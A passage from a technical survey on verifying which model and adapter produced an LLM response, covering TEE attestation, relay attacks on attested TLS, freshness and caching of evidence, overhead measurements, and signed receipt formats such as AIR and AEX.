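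Tsyrulnikov therefore requires one document to contain both the key and the measurements. As of July 2026, his own software met this rule only on Nitro. On TDX, its receipts referred to a quote generated at startup, while a separate quote covered the key. Under the draft's rules, nobody may present those TDX receipts as proof that a response came from a TEE.

The server must use the receipt key only to sign receipts, because a client may accept anything signed with that key as a receipt. If the server also used the key to sign log entries containing text from users, an attacker might submit text that, once signed, could pass as a receipt for a model that never ran. If the server needs to sign anything else, it should create another key and have the hardware attest it separately.

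A quote also cannot show that the private key is hard to guess, because the hardware signs whatever report data the software supplies without checking how the software made the key. Sardar and colleagues cite a 2025 vulnerability in AMD's Zen 5 processors, where an instruction for generating random numbers could return numbers that were not random enough and still report success. Software that relied on them could produce a predictable key, and the quote would still look normal.

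### A valid quote from the wrong machine

A quote is only data, so anyone who receives it can pass it on. The attestation reports from Meta's service contained no nonce or timestamp when Trail of Bits first reviewed it. An attacker who broke into a single TEE could have kept its report and connection keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server. Each report now includes a nonce from the client's opening message.

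In a relay attack, an attacker forwards the client's request to a genuine machine and returns a fresh quote from it. A nonce does not prevent this, so many systems also put the server's public key in the report data and use the matching private key to authenticate the connection over TLS, the standard encryption protocol. An attacker without the private key cannot complete the TLS handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys.

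Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet used ProVerif to test what happens if the private key leaks. ProVerif searches for a sequence of messages that violates a security property, assuming that the cryptography is unbreakable and the attacker controls the network. Sardar and colleagues describe three properties, from weakest to strongest: the evidence depends on the secret that the two sides agree on, on the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, or on the key that encrypts the client's application data.

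The team studied seven designs that produce the quote during the handshake. Each design's report data contained a nonce, the server's public key, a value that TLS derives early in the handshake, or a combination of these. All seven allowed relay attacks.

The four systems studied were Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation in TEEs; Meta's service; Contrast; and a demonstration project from an industry consortium. *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI's response by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, accepts the finding that none of the four had even the weakest property, and explains how the attack works on Cocos AI. The attacker forwards the client's nonce to the genuine server, which returns a certificate with a valid quote. The attacker passes this certificate to the client and completes the handshake with the stolen key. Every check succeeds, but the client now shares its encryption keys with the attacker.

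The flaw arises because the server produces its evidence before the key that will encrypt the application data exists, so the evidence cannot depend on that key, as Van Lare (2026) explains in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, and recommends the company's approach of attesting the machine first and then giving it a secret to authenticate connections. This removes the timing problem, but an attacker who can extract a TLS key from a TEE could presumably extract that secret too.

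The main disagreement is over how much it matters that the attack assumes a leaked private key. Miladinovic and colleagues maintain that their old design is secure if the key never leaves the TEE, though they concede that researchers have extracted secrets from TEEs before. The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. It is serious because attestation should add protection beyond ordinary TLS, and in these designs one leaked key removes that protection.

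Cocos AI changed its design in version 0.9.0. According to Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, the server now attests after the handshake and uses this report data:

report data = hash(public key ‖ exporter(label, nonce))

The exporter is a TLS function that derives a value from the secrets of the current connection. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the genuine server. The two connections have different secrets, so the value in the genuine server's quote does not match the one the client computes.

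This design follows an IETF draft that Sardar helped to write and that Trail of Bits also recommends. In his April 2026 talk, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar said that formal analysis of the proposal was still under way. Even with a sound design, the code that checks the evidence must be correct. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed that its older handshake code could accept evidence from AMD machines even when the report data was empty or missing.

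Sardar and colleagues report that other developers have responded too: the industry consortium archived its demonstration project in July 2026, and in September the vendor Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake. That month, the researchers still considered both Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable. In its October 2026 update, Meta describes report data that covers the public key and the client's nonce, but mentions no value derived from the connection's secrets.

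IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) defines a diversion attack as one in which an attacker who has the hardware attestation key of any one machine in the world redirects the client to that machine. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys with equipment costing under $1,000. Meta now publishes a list of its authorised machines, so a client can reject a quote from any other chip.

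Receipts are less exposed to relay attacks than connections are, provided the receipt key is separate from the transport key. An attacker with only the transport key can read the conversation and change the answer, but cannot sign a receipt for the changed text. If the attacker forwards a genuine answer with its receipt, the receipt still correctly identifies the model. But if the receipt key leaks, the attacker can forge receipts, and tying the quote to the connection will not help an auditor who later has only the receipt.

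### Joining the GPU's evidence to the CPU's

The CPU's quote covers the software in the confidential VM but not the GPU, which signs its own report. During startup, Meta's VM checks this report by comparing the GPU's firmware and configuration with reference values from Nvidia. It accepts only the firmware versions that Meta deploys. If any check fails, the VM shuts down. Otherwise, the GPU driver opens an encrypted channel to the GPU using SPDM, a standard protocol for securing connections between devices.

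The client can rely on these checks for the same reason it can rely on a reported weights digest. The CPU's quote identifies the VM's software, and that software will not run the model on a GPU that fails the checks. A client that doesn't want to rely on the VM's checks can also ask for the GPU's report.

The protection is weaker when a model needs several GPUs, because Nvidia's Hopper generation does not encrypt the links between them. Meta is concerned that someone could intercept user data on those links. Anyone who could alter that data could also change the model's output. Meta notes, however, that the links are very fast and that no commercial equipment exists for tapping them.

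A receipt in Tsyrulnikov's format covers only the CPU side. Tsyrulnikov produced one on a Google Cloud machine with an H100 in confidential mode, and it contained only TDX evidence. Such a receipt can support the claim that attested software hashed a particular set of artifacts and signed a particular request and response. The draft forbids presenting it as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode, so the client needs separate evidence for that. Without GPU protection, the host could alter the weights on their way to the GPU even if the server loaded the right files and reported D_A correctly.

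## Choosing between per-boot, per-session and per-request attestation

The hardware signs a quote once, but the server may keep answering requests for weeks afterward. The operator has to decide how often to request a new quote, and the client how old a quote to accept. The usual options are one quote when the machine starts, one for each client session, or one for each response.

### What each option proves

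Under per-boot attestation, the server software requests one quote soon after it starts and gives it to every client. The quote proves that a genuine machine started the measured software and that this software committed to a receipt key. Tsyrulnikov observes that the quote behind a receipt typically dates from startup. Such a receipt shows that a key from an attested machine signed the record, but the quote may be weeks older than the response. A client that checks only the quote would not notice if, in the meantime, the operator had loaded another adapter, an intruder had copied the receipt key, or the chip's manufacturer had revoked the firmware.

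Under per-session attestation, the client requests evidence whenever it opens a connection and checks it before sending a prompt. This shows that the machine was running the measured software at about the time the session began. The same things can still go wrong during the session, so a connection that stays open all day gives the client little more assurance than a per-boot quote would.

Under per-request attestation, the server obtains a new quote for every response and puts a hash of the request and response in the report data, so the quote covers that exchange directly. An intruder who has copied the receipt key to another computer cannot obtain such a quote for a forged response.

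However, a new quote can contain old measurements. The hardware measures software as it loads and keeps the result until the machine restarts. If someone takes over the server program through a bug an hour after startup, the next quote will contain the same measurements as the first. The digest D_A is also only as new as the last load. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the standard reference on attestation roles and messages, warns that values in the evidence may be much older than the signature, and makes the signer responsible for ensuring they are still correct. For a model server, this responsibility falls on the measured software, which has to update the digest whenever it loads an adapter. If it doesn't, new quotes will still contain the old digest, however often the server attests.

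### Fresh evidence and recent evidence

The IETF calls evidence fresh if it still reflects the machine's latest state. Nobody can guarantee this, because the machine may change immediately after the hardware signs the evidence. A client can only limit the time between signing and use to what it is willing to accept.

A verifier can check that evidence is strictly fresh by sending a nonce, since a quote can't be older than the nonce it contains. It can also read a timestamp and accept anything within an age limit, but this only shows that the evidence is recent.

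Recent evidence is weaker because the client has to trust a clock. Many TEEs have no clock of their own and take the time from the untrusted host. Receipts in Tsyrulnikov's format include the time the inference finished, but a compromised server could write a false time, or sign receipts in advance and release them later. According to the draft, clients that check only the time should therefore treat the result as "recentness, not freshness". The timestamp in an attestation token is more reliable because it comes from the verification service and the operator can't alter it.

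A nonce proves that a receipt is fresh only to the party that chose the nonce. If a client picks a nonce at noon and receives a receipt that contains it, the client knows that the server signed the receipt after noon. An auditor who reads the receipt a year later cannot tell whether the client picked the nonce at noon or the operator picked it a week earlier and signed the receipt then. For the same reason, a nonce that the server generates for itself does not protect the client against replay. An auditor needs a timestamp from an independent party, such as a public log that countersigns each receipt. Even that timestamp shows only that the receipt existed by a certain time, and the model may have run much earlier.

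Guan points out that a long random nonce in the request also acts as a salt, so an observer who sees the receipt can't guess a short request from its hash.

Another option, a compromise between nonces and clocks, is for a distributor to broadcast a new identifier at regular intervals and for every server to put the latest one in its evidence. One quote can then serve all the clients in an interval. An auditor who trusts the distributor's record of past identifiers can also tell that the quote is no older than the identifier in it, which a client's private nonce would not show. But an attacker who delays the broadcast to a client can pass off an old quote as current, and the IETF notes that protecting the messages against reordering and loss does not prevent this.

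The age limit can matter a great deal. In *ACLE-MCP*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a system that checks a remote server just before it runs a tool for an AI agent. With an age limit of 50 milliseconds on the evidence, the system blocked all the test calls in which the server's state changed between the check and the call. It blocked 60% of them at 500 milliseconds and none at 5 seconds.

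These percentages depend on the delays built into the tests, so they don't predict what a real service would catch. But they illustrate that an age limit helps only with requests that arrive after the old evidence expires. If a token lasts five minutes and the operator changes the machine after one minute, a client relying on the token alone would trust the machine for another four.

In the same tests, checking the server again for every call added little latency. Turning off the cache raised the number of calls to the verifier from 27 to 210, but the 95th-percentile latency rose only from 21.8 to 23.5 milliseconds. However, the verifier was simulated, and real hardware with a GPU takes much longer.

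### Per-session attestation in practice

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a commercial service, Model Vault Encrypted, that gives clients either fresh or recent evidence depending on the processor. On AMD machines, the customer's program sends a new nonce each time it fetches the server's public key. It receives the raw evidence and checks the CPU's part itself, while Nvidia's verification service checks the GPU's measurements. On Intel machines, the server responds to a nonce from Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, and receives an attestation token, valid for a few minutes, which the customer's program then checks. Cohere states that the result reflects the environment's current state on both types of machine, but on Intel machines the result may be as old as the token.

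Checking evidence once per session can be quick. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a gateway in an AWS Nitro Enclave that forwards requests to an outside model provider. At the 95th percentile, verifying the gateway's attestation took 4.8 milliseconds and setting up the encrypted session took another 4.0. Users would not notice either delay, because they waited about 1.3 seconds for the first byte of a response. However, the evidence covers only the gateway's software, not the provider's machines that ran the model.

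### OpenPcc's cached token

*OpenPcc* measured the overhead of attesting both a TDX machine and its H100 GPU. The test ran Llama-3 8B on vLLM, a widely used server program.

When the server starts, it generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. To connect, a client asks a gateway for evidence. If the gateway has an unexpired token for that server, it returns the token. Otherwise it forwards the request to the server, which collects a TDX quote and a GPU report and sends both to Intel Trust Authority. Intel returns a signed composite token that covers both, and the gateway stores it. The token expires after 300 seconds.

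The client then makes three checks:

1. Signature. The client downloads Intel's public keys and verifies that Intel signed the token.
2. Claims. The client confirms that the token is still valid, that nobody can debug the VM, that the GPU has secure boot on and debugging off, and that the GPU's measurements match Nvidia's. It also compares the digest of the VM's firmware with a known value.
3. Key. The client hashes Intel's nonce together with the server's public key and compares the result with the report data.

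If all three succeed, the client derives an encryption key for the session and reuses it until the token expires.

These checks do not cover the weights. The design also calls for comparing published measurements of OpenPcc's software, and the security analysis describes measurements of the kernel and application code. Those would identify the server program but not the weights or adapter it loads. OpenPcc is meant to keep prompts private, so this is more a limit of scope than a flaw. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) similarly places the loading and use of adapters outside what OpenPcc evaluated. To use OpenPcc for provenance, an operator would have to add a manifest digest to the report data or to signed receipts.

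The client also cannot verify for itself that the evidence is fresh, because Intel chose the nonce. It relies on Intel to have chosen a new one and on the token's expiry time to limit the evidence's age.

Each attestation took 2,032 milliseconds once the system had warmed up and 3,305 milliseconds from a cold start. Both times include calls to Intel's and Nvidia's verification services. The client's three checks took 1.53 milliseconds in total.

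Responses were only slightly slower for a client that already had a valid token. The median increase in time to first token (TTFT), the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output, was 6.73% across 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The largest increase was 28.9%, for a single short prompt, which gave the GPU the least work. The median slowdown in generating the rest of the text was 3.78%. These figures include the slowdown from running the processor and GPU in confidential mode, so attestation accounts for only part of them. They exclude the two-second wait for a new token because each is a median over 50 requests made after ten warm-up requests.

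### Spreading the cost over many responses

If the server answers N requests between one token and the next, the average attestation cost per response is:

cost = 2,032/N + 1.53 milliseconds

*OpenPcc* produced 88 tokens per second when it handled one request at a time. A 128-token response therefore takes about 1.45 seconds, and the server can complete 41 responses in a minute or 206 in five minutes.

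| Responses per attestation token (N) | Cost per response |
|---|---|
| 1 (a new token every time) | 2,033.5 ms |
| 41 (one minute) | 51.1 ms |
| 100 | 21.9 ms |
| 206 (five minutes) | 11.4 ms |
| 1,000 | 3.6 ms |

Attestation would take longer than the 1.45 seconds needed to generate the text if every response required a new token. Reusing each token for five minutes reduces the added time to about 0.8% of the generation time.

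OpenPcc reports a five-minute overhead under 11 milliseconds, but its formula gives 11.4 and falls below 11 only with at least 215 responses. The formula also slightly overestimates the overhead because it counts the 1.53 milliseconds of checks for every response, while a client that stores its verdict makes the checks only once per token. For a single client, counting them once lowers the average to 9.9 milliseconds.

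The delay in these averages falls almost entirely on the first client to connect after a token expires, which waits the full two seconds. An operator could avoid this wait by having the gateway fetch the next token before the old one expires.

On a busy server, attestation takes almost no time per response. With 64 simultaneous requests and short prompts, OpenPcc produced roughly 60 tokens per second for each request, or about 30 complete responses per second in total. If the token is renewed every five minutes, the attestation time is spread over 9,000 responses, which adds 0.2 milliseconds to each. Renewing it every minute would raise this to about 1.1 milliseconds. Saving attestation time is therefore a poor reason for a busy operator to make tokens last longer than a few minutes.

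### Cheaper evidence for every response

A per-session token doesn't identify what produced a particular response. An operator can link each response to what produced it without a two-second attestation each time, by signing every response with an attested key or by covering many responses with one attestation quote.

Duddu and He built both into their Trusted Model Environment. Their attested signing key works like the receipt key in Tsyrulnikov's format. If the record contains the client's nonce, the client knows the signature is fresh, even though the quote behind the key is older.

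To cover many responses with one quote, the software builds a Merkle tree, as dm-verity does for disk blocks. Suppose four parties, A to D, each receive a result. The software hashes each party's query and output into a leaf, L, and combines the leaves:

root = hash( hash(L_A ‖ L_B) ‖ hash(L_C ‖ L_D) )

The hardware then signs one quote that covers the root. Party C receives L_D and hash(L_A ‖ L_B), computes L_C from its own query and output, and uses these to compute the root. If the result matches the root in the quote, C's output was part of the batch. C learns nothing about the other parties' data as long as the software salts each leaf. With 1,000 results in a batch, each party would need ten hashes, or 320 bytes. Each client's nonce can go into that client's leaf, which makes the quote fresh for all of them.

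Duddu and He timed both methods on a task in which two to six parties compare private sets. With one quote per batch, hashing and attestation took 9.2 to 10.9 milliseconds per party for two parties and 6.1 to 6.6 for six. With the signing key, they took 0.42 to 0.62 milliseconds per party. These figures exclude the one-time hashing of the weights.

On a question-answering task, the hardware method added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time, and the signing key added about one twenty-fourth as much. A chat service should expect higher percentages, because the running time here apparently includes the 8.6 seconds a second model spent checking each answer for leaks. An added ten milliseconds would be about 0.7% of OpenPcc's 1.45-second response, which is still small.

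The times are also far below OpenPcc's 2,032 milliseconds, although both systems use TDX and an H100. Signing a TDX quote seems to take only milliseconds, so most of OpenPcc's delay probably comes from collecting the GPU's report and waiting for the outside verification services.

A receipt-signing key suits conversation better than a Merkle tree, because the server can sign each response as soon as it is complete. With a Merkle tree, the server can't request the quote until the last response in the batch is ready, so clients whose responses finished earlier have to wait for their proof. A chat service could send the text immediately and the proof a few seconds later. The advantage of a Merkle tree is that there is no receipt-signing key for an intruder to steal, because the hardware's signature covers the responses themselves.

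A stolen key is more dangerous the longer the server keeps using it. OpenPcc's server uses the same encryption key until it restarts, so a stolen copy works until then, however often the gateway fetches a new token. Cohere instead rotates its encryption keys inside the protected environment. Receipt keys should also be rotated. If the server generates a new one for each quote, a stolen key is useful only until clients stop accepting the quote that covers it.

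### A new hardware attestation for every response

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct method, in which the enclave requests a new attestation document for each user input. The system runs a developer's private agent in an AWS Nitro Enclave together with an open-source guardrail, a program that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs against safety rules. Each attestation document contains the measurement of the guardrail program and a hash of the input and response.

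Generating the attestation document took 97.8 milliseconds and verifying it took 5.1. Responses took 2.4 to 2.8 seconds inside the enclave, so the document added about 4%. Running in the enclave slowed the guardrails and responses by 25% to 38%, because of encryption and network proxies, and this slowdown would occur even with one attestation per boot. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the enclave needs more memory.

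The researchers simulated attacks by changing the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation document in 100 trials and the response in another 100. Verification detected every attack.

A new attestation document for every response still doesn't identify the model. The enclave measures the guardrail program but not the agent, which it loads afterwards. In the experiments, the agent called GPT-5.1 through an outside API. The developer could change the agent's instructions between two responses and both documents would verify. Jin and colleagues accept this to keep the agent private, and they warn against presenting the proof as evidence of safety. A provenance system could use this method but would have to add the manifest digest to the hash.

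The hash also contains no separate nonce. If a user asks the same question twice, the operator could return the first response again with its original document, and the hash would still match. A user can prevent this by putting a random string in the question.

This method takes about 100 milliseconds on Nitro, which is practical for an agent that takes seconds to respond. On a TDX machine with a GPU, a full check by outside verifiers would take about two seconds per response. That may be acceptable for a few important decisions a day, but not for conversation.

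### When to reuse cached evidence

Anyone, even a gateway that the client doesn't trust, can store a token and pass it on, because changing the token would break its signature. Only the client or a verifier it trusts may decide whether to accept the token. A client can also store its verdict, as OpenPcc's client does, and skip the checks until the token expires.

The client should test the token's age at every request, and not only when it opens the connection. IETF gives the condition in this form:

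time of request − time the verifier issued the token < the client's age limit

If the token has an expiry time, the request must also come before then. It matters when the client starts counting, because a gateway might hand over a token that is already 299 seconds old. If the client then counted 300 seconds from the token's arrival, it could rely on evidence almost ten minutes old. A client that used its own nonce can count from when it sent the nonce, using only its own clock.

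The client can choose the limit by estimating how many responses it would receive before noticing a change. At OpenPcc's speed for a single stream, a five-minute limit allows up to 206 responses. A client that would accept no more than 40 should set the limit at about one minute.

Some events should void the cache before the time is up:

- Restart. The machine may have started different software, and the old quote no longer describes it. The server should generate new keys at every start, so that clients have to fetch new evidence.
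- A change of artifacts. If the quote itself contains the manifest digest, loading another adapter makes the quote out of date. If the digest is in each receipt, the quote remains usable, but the client must compare the digest in every receipt with the one it expects. A stored verdict that "this server runs D_A" is not enough.
- Revoked or outdated firmware. A token issued the day before a revocation would be rejected on its age alone, but one issued a minute before would still look valid. A client that can't tolerate this has to look up revocations itself.
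- A change in reference values. When someone finds a serious flaw in the server software, the client should remove that version's measurement from its accepted list and discard every verdict that relied on it.

Fresh attestation evidence protects against outdated or revoked firmware only if the client rejects machines that run it. Tsyrulnikov requires this of any client that wants production-level assurance. *OpenPcc's* client accepts the status "OutOfDate", so it would keep trusting a machine with outdated firmware however often the machine attested.

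Ding and colleagues suggest cancelling cached evidence by notifying clients when the server's workload changes. This works if the attested software sends the notice and the client receives it, but the operator controls the network and can block the notice. Expiry needs no cooperation from the operator, so clients should use notices only to shorten the life of cached evidence, never to extend it.

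An operator that serves adapters A and B to many customers gets the best trade-off by renewing the quote every few minutes, creating a new receipt key each time, and signing a receipt for every response. The other options suit narrower needs. In the table, a break-in means that an intruder takes over the measured software while it is running. None of the options reliably detects this.

| What the client needs | Attestation to use | What can still change unseen | Added time |
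|---|---|---|---|
| To know which software the machine started | One quote per boot | Anything after startup, including the adapter | None after startup |
| A recent check, with no record of each response | A cached token that lasts about five minutes | Anything since the verifier issued the token | About 11 ms per response on a quiet server, 0.2 ms on a busy one |
| Protection against replayed evidence when connecting | One quote per session, with the client's own nonce | Anything since the session began | About 2 s per session at *OpenPcc's* speed |
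| A record of the adapter behind each response | A quote every few minutes and a signed receipt per response | Theft of the receipt key, or a break-in | About 0.5 ms per response, plus the shared cost of the quote |
| Proof for many results that can wait, such as an overnight job | One quote over a Merkle root | A break-in | 6 to 11 ms per party in Duddu and He's small batches |
| The strongest evidence for a few important responses | A new quote for each response | A break-in | About 100 ms on Nitro, or 2 s at *OpenPcc's* speed |

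## Signing each response

A quote that the server renews every few minutes identifies a machine and its software. To tie a response to D_A, the server must also sign a receipt for that response with a key that the quote covers. Tsyrulnikov's Attested Inference Receipt (AIR) is a format for these receipts. Each one covers a single request that one model answered on one attested server.

AIR is an individual Internet-Draft, meaning its author submitted it and no IETF working group has adopted it. Tsyrulnikov published the latest version, 02, on 5 July 2026, and it expires on 6 January 2027. Both implementations it lists come from Cyntrisec, Tsyrulnikov's company, and neither is a production system. Details of the format may still change.

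### What an AIR receipt contains

A receipt is a short binary message in COSE_Sign1, a standard signed format. It has a header that names the signature algorithm, a second header, a payload and a 64-byte Ed25519 signature. The signature does not cover the second header, so AIR requires the server to leave it empty and the client to reject the receipt if it isn't. AIR also allows only one algorithm, which stops an attacker from making the client use a weaker one.

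The payload holds 16 required fields, called claims, and up to two optional ones. The signature covers all of them, but it proves only that the server wrote them. Tsyrulnikov therefore groups the claims by what else a client could check them against, and the receipt below follows that grouping. It is for a question that adapter A answered on an Intel TDX machine. The values are invented, and the hashes are again cut to eight characters.

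```
ON THE SERVER'S WORD ALONE
iss                    Example Hosting
iat                    1796119200   1 December 2026, 10:00:00 UTC
cti                    9b41c7e0     unique receipt ID
eat_profile            AIR v1
model_id               support-8b
model_version          2026.11
model_hash_scheme      sha256-manifest
policy_version         2026.11
sequence_number        207
execution_time_ms      1450
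memory_peak_mb         19200
security_mode          production

CLIENT CAN RECOMPUTE OR COMPARE
eat_nonce              c2f7081d     chosen by the client
model_hash             7c19e5b3     D_A
request_hash           40e8b91a
response_hash          d3165f7c

CLIENT CAN CHECK AGAINST THE QUOTE
attestation_doc_hash   8ea20b64     hash of the TDX quote
enclave_measurements   MRTD, RTMR0, RTMR1, RTMR2, RTMR3

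signature              64 bytes
```

The hashes, nonce, measurements, receipt ID and signature total 480 bytes at full length. With the text fields, the receipt is under 1 KB.

A dishonest server can write whatever it likes in the twelve claims at the top. The model name there is no better as evidence than the name in an ordinary API reply. A client that needs production assurance must reject receipts whose security mode is `evaluation`, but a mode of `production` is no reason to trust a receipt, because a dishonest server would write that too.

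The server itself copied the measurements into the receipt, so they count as hardware evidence only after the client has compared each one, byte for byte, with the same register in a quote it has verified.

On TDX, the quote that covers the receipt key also contains a nonce, and Tsyrulnikov requires the client to check that this nonce matches the one in the receipt. If an operator shares one quote among many clients, the quote can't match every client's nonce. The operator can leave the nonce out of the receipts, but clients must then remember receipt IDs and reject repeats. A client can also guard against old receipts by putting a random string in the request, because the request hash covers it.

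### How one hash identifies the base model and the adapter

AIR has one model hash and no field for an adapter. The operator can't add a field, because clients must reject receipts with claims that the draft does not define. The adapter's hash therefore has to go into `model_hash`.

Whether a receipt identifies the adapter depends on the hashing method. If the operator joined the four base shards and hashed the result, receipts for adapters A and B would contain the same model hash. With the `sha256-manifest` method, `model_hash` is the manifest digest, so one 32-byte value commits to the four shards, the adapter's matrices and configuration file, and everything else the manifest lists. If adapter B had answered the question, the receipt would contain 2ea6904f instead of 7c19e5b3, even if the model name and version were the same.

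A client that finds 2ea6904f needs the manifest to see what changed, but the receipt does not include it. The operator should publish every manifest under its digest and keep old ones for as long as anyone might want to check an old receipt. It should also publish the manifest's exact layout, because the draft doesn't fix a format. The draft gives weights, tokenizer and configuration files as examples of what a manifest may list. An adapter easily fits that description, but server flags and a hidden system prompt fit less clearly.

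### What the model hash proves

The client can compare `model_hash` with a reference value, which it cannot do with a name. But D_A is not secret, so a server running another model could copy it into every receipt.

A match therefore counts only if the client also accepts the quote, its link to the receipt key, and the measured server software. That software must hash the files it loads, write into each receipt the digest of the adapter it applied to that request, and sign only a response produced by that model and adapter.

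The request and response hashes commit to two strings of bytes, but Tsyrulnikov notes that they do not prove that the model produced the response from the request. A server could load the right files, forward the prompt to a cheaper model on another machine, and sign the answer that came back, and every hash in the receipt would still be correct. Anyone reviewing the server's code therefore has to trace the files from the disk to the digest and also trace the response from the model to the signature, which is easy to overlook.

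### AEX, which signs at the API boundary

AIR assumes the signer is inside the machine that runs the model. Guan's AEX, published in March 2026, works with the JSON messages that clients and APIs already exchange. The provider, or a gateway in front of it, adds one field called `attestation` to each reply and leaves the rest unchanged, so existing programs keep working. The field contains a hash of the request, a hash of the output and a signature over both. A client can mark the signature as required, and a service that can't provide one should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

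The client also chooses how strictly the signature binds its request, because some gateways have good reasons to add fields, such as an identifier for tracing. There are three modes:

- `full` binds the whole request.
- `top_level_exclude` binds everything except the fields the client names.
- `top_level_include` binds only the fields the client names, and records which of them were absent.

Recording absent fields lets the client detect additions. If a client names the `tools` field but sends no tools, and a gateway inserts a list of tools, the hash changes and the client notices. The looser modes don't protect the fields they leave unbound, so a client that binds only its messages would not notice a gateway changing the temperature.

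Many APIs stream a response, sending it in small chunks as the model produces it. Signing each chunk separately would not stop someone from dropping or reordering chunks, so Guan links them in a hash chain. Leaving out some fixed labels, the calculation is:

H_i = hash(i ‖ chunk i)

chain_0 = hash(request hash ‖ effective request hash)

chain_i = hash(chain_(i−1) ‖ H_i)

The effective request is the one the server ran after any accepted rewriting. If nobody rewrote the request, the two hashes are the same. After the last chunk, n, the server signs chain_n. Each chain value depends on all earlier ones, so changing, removing, inserting or swapping any chunk changes chain_n. The chain starts from the request, so nobody can attach the stream to a different request.

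Without a TEE, AEX proves that whoever holds the signing key vouched for this output as the answer to this request. That is weaker than proof of which weights ran, but it is still useful because the signature covers the whole reply, including any model name in it. A provider that sold one model under another's name would then have signed a false statement, which the customer could show to an auditor or a court. The provider could deny having sent an unsigned reply.

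The two designs can also work together. Guan suggests that a TEE could act as the signer. If the attested server also put D_A in the JSON reply, the AEX signature would cover it. The client would then get both AIR's link to the model and AEX's rules for requests and streams. Guan's prototype took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds to check a reply, depending on the scenario, though it used a simulator instead of a language model.

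### Raw bytes, canonical JSON or tokens

A client can check a hash only by hashing exactly what the server hashed. AIR lets each server choose what to hash, so two servers that both follow the draft might hash the same request differently. An operator has to publish which method it uses.

The simplest method is to hash the raw bytes of the response. Phala, a company that sells access to models through an attested gateway, does this. According to Phala's *Verify Signature*, the hash of a streamed response includes the framing around each chunk. Hashing raw bytes leaves no ambiguity about what was hashed, but the check fails if a proxy reformats the JSON, even when the content is unchanged. Most programs parse a reply as it arrives and discard the original bytes, so the client library in Phala's *TypeScript SDK* hashes the bytes while the program reads them.

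AEX hashes canonical JSON instead. For example, `{"temperature":1.0,"top_p":0.9}` and `{"top_p": 0.9, "temperature": 1}` mean the same thing but contain different bytes. Canonicalization rewrites both in the same standard form, with sorted keys, no spaces and a fixed way of writing numbers, so they produce the same hash.

Software libraries disagree about some of the details. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, an Internet-Draft for receipts that an operator signs without a TEE, lists several traps:

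- Some libraries write "é" as it is, and others as an escape code. Chueayen requires the literal character.
- Libraries format very small and very large numbers differently. Chueayen has the signer round them first.
- If a field appears twice, one program may use the first value and another the last. Chueayen rejects such receipts, since a single signed message could then have two meanings.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for verifying the output of commercial model APIs, avoids these ambiguities by encoding the type and length of every value. Its encoding distinguishes a missing field from a null value, an empty string and an empty list. For instance, a server might insert its default system prompt when that field is missing but not when it is empty.

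Hashing only the text is riskier. EigenCloud's *Verify Signature* describes a signature over a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined with no separators. Suppose a user asks "Is this safe?" and the model answers "Not always safe". Someone could move "Not " from the start of the answer to the end of the question. The model would then appear to have answered "always safe", but the signature would still match because the joined text would be the same. The signed text also leaves out the temperature and the labels that distinguish system instructions from user messages.

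A server could also hash the tokens, which are what the model reads. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a TEE hashes the applicant's submission and, separately, the full model input, which also includes the system prompt and scoring rubric. An auditor who is allowed to see the secret prompt can check the full input, but an applicant cannot.

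A complete manifest makes a hash of the input tokens mostly unnecessary. D_A already covers the tokenizer, template and system prompt, so D_A and the request together determine the input tokens, apart from any inserted date. A separate hash is worth adding when the operator inserts different content into each request, such as documents retrieved from a database. For output, hashing the text is better than hashing the tokens, because different token sequences can produce the same text and the client may have only the text.

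Whichever method the server uses, an observer can guess a yes-or-no answer from its hash, just as they can guess a short system prompt from its hash. Adding a secret salt before hashing prevents this, but then only people with the salt can check the hash.

### Gateways that rewrite requests

A company's gateway might add a paragraph of policy to every request an employee sends before passing it to the attested server. The server's receipt would then cover the longer request, so it would not match the employee's hash of the original. The employee could not tell this gateway from a dishonest relay that inserted a hidden prompt.

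AEX handles this by having the gateway sign a receipt that contains hashes of the request before and after the change and a label for the policy the gateway applied. If several gateways alter the request, their receipts must form an unbroken chain from the client's request to the one the server ran. The client can then identify who changed its request and decide whether to accept that. It can't see what the change was unless the gateway discloses the new text, and Guan doesn't guarantee that an accepted change is reasonable. Gateways that edit the output, for example to remove personal data, sign similar receipts.

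Phala's gateway records each stage in one receipt. Phala's *Receipt* describes a log with hashes of the request as the gateway received it, after any middleware, and as the gateway forwarded it. The log also has hashes of the response as it arrived from the model's server and as it went to the client. If the received and forwarded hashes match, the gateway changed nothing.

However, Phala's receipt identifies the model by name and contains no hash of the weights. It refers to a separate record of the gateway's check on the model's server. The client would also need a receipt from that server to link the response to D_A. The request and response hashes in the server's receipt should match the hashes of the request the gateway forwarded and the response it received.

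### Streams that stop midway

AIR uses one hash of the complete response, so the server can't sign the receipt until it has produced the last token. Phala's receipts have the same limitation. Phala's *Receipts and sessions* explains that the client can get the receipt's ID before a stream ends but should fetch the receipt afterwards. A person reading a streamed response therefore sees most of it before there is any proof of where it came from, and a program that acts on the response should wait for the receipt.

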